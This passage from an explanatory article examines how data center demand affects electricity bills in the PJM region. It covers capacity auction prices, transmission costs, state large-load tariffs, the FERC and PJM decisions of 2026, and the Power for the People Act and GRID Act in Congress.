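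Comparing states is most misleading here because the July price applied throughout PJM, so a data center planned in Virginia can raise bills in New Jersey. In IER's test, a price increase in a state with fewer data centers counts as evidence that data centers aren't to blame. IER's data also end in 2025, and the first of the high capacity prices took effect in June of that year. Pyle and Simmons acknowledge that their conclusion "may or may not change in the future," but PJM had already set higher prices through May 2028 when they wrote this.

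PJM's costs rose in 2025 more because of the cost of the electricity itself than because of capacity. Wholesale power there cost $67 billion, up from $43.5 billion in 2024, according to monitor figures reported by Utility Dive. Capacity grew from 6.5% of the total to about 16%, accounting for roughly a third of the increase. The electricity itself accounted for nearly 60%, and much of that probably reflects higher gas prices. Data centers also raised the cost of electricity by adding to demand, but the monitor's $29.4 billion doesn't include that effect.

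$29.4 billion comes to about $110 per person per year when spread over PJM's 67 million residents and four years. Households pay less than that in capacity charges, since businesses and data centers pay part of the total. The amount is still much larger than the savings researchers found for earlier years.

Utility Dive reported that bills should change little when the 2028–29 capacity price takes effect, because it is close to the previous one. Customers will therefore keep paying the higher charge. Peter Cavan of Unison Energy estimates that an industrial customer using 10 megawatts will pay around $70,000 a month for capacity in 2028, compared with about $6,000 in 2024.

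Transmission adds to the cost. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis that found customers in seven PJM states were charged $4.3 billion in 2024 for projects to connect data centers. A developer may pay for its own substation while the utility classifies larger upgrades farther away as improvements for everyone. Many data centers have confidential contracts with utilities, so consumer advocates have difficulty checking whether the data centers pay their share.

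### Separate rates for large users

Many states are trying to solve this with large-load tariffs, which are separate prices and terms for customers such as data centers. A typical tariff commits the customer to a long contract and a minimum payment, even if it uses less power than it requested. This protects other customers if the utility builds a line for a data center that closes early or never opens.

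Oregon has passed a law that requires utilities to charge data centers a different rate from other industries. Rivera Rivota and colleagues reported in June 2026 that Delaware had paused new connections above 25 megawatts while its regulator worked on a tariff, and that Ohio was preparing to replace a moratorium on new data centers with a tariff. At least six more states were taking similar steps. Deciding which costs belong to a data center is difficult because a new line or power plant rarely serves only one customer.

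A state tariff also can't easily undo a higher price in a regional auction. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House on 4 March to pay for the power and infrastructure their data centers need. The pledge has no penalties, and Bowring says the companies can't keep it under PJM's current rules, because data centers and households buy capacity in the same auction. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or, if they can't, buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts.

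### PJM and the federal regulator

Both Republicans and Democrats have supported making data centers pay. In January 2026 the Trump administration and a bipartisan group of 13 governors urged PJM to have technology companies bid for 15-year contracts that would finance new power plants. The administration's position is hard to reconcile with IER's. Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don’t raise rates. Does it matter?* points out that the White House treats the link between data centers and high prices as proven.

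Turning the idea into rules has been slow. In June, FERC ordered grid operators to fix their rules for data centers but did not go as far as the administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). PJM planned a one-time "backstop" purchase of capacity to cover its shortfall. In September, FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

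The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), released on 8 October, urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need. Days later, Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026) reported that FERC had rejected most of another PJM plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. That plan would have let PJM cut power to large users that hadn't brought matching new generation.

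Meanwhile, the expected shortage has shrunk. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, cited in Howland's *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026), estimate that the backstop purchase could be as small as 630 megawatts, down from 6,800, because utilities have lowered their forecasts for large users. This supports the monitor's complaint about the auctions. Much of the demand that helped keep the price at the cap in July may not appear on schedule, but PJM has already set the price.

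The next auction, for 2029–30, could repeat the problem. PJM scheduled it for December 2026, before it usually finishes its new demand forecast in February. PJM is introducing stricter checks on data center projects for that forecast, according to *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), an August letter in which the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, asked PJM to prevent excessive prices. Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (2026) reports that in November, consumer advocates from several states and the market monitor asked PJM to delay the auction, warning that it could unnecessarily cost customers billions of dollars.

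Grid operators also responded in November to FERC's June order. PJM proposed to study new power plants and new large users together in a one-year review, and other operators proposed rules on flexible demand, customers that bring their own capacity, and cost disclosure, Howland reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

### Bills in Congress

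Two Senate bills would go further than the White House pledge by putting requirements into law. The Power for the People Act, from Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, would create a separate connection queue for data centers, make them pay for the grid upgrades they need, and encourage states to set separate rates for them. Paul Tonko, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House.

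The GRID Act, sponsored by Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, would bar data centers larger than 20 megawatts from connecting to the grid unless they could show that they wouldn't raise prices for other customers. That would be hard to show in a region like PJM, where any large addition to demand can affect the auction price. Hawley also joined Democrat Elizabeth Warren in asking the EIA to make data centers report their energy use, which would give researchers better data than a count of buildings.

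Both bills were still proposals in June, when Rivera Rivota and colleagues published their review. Either bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.
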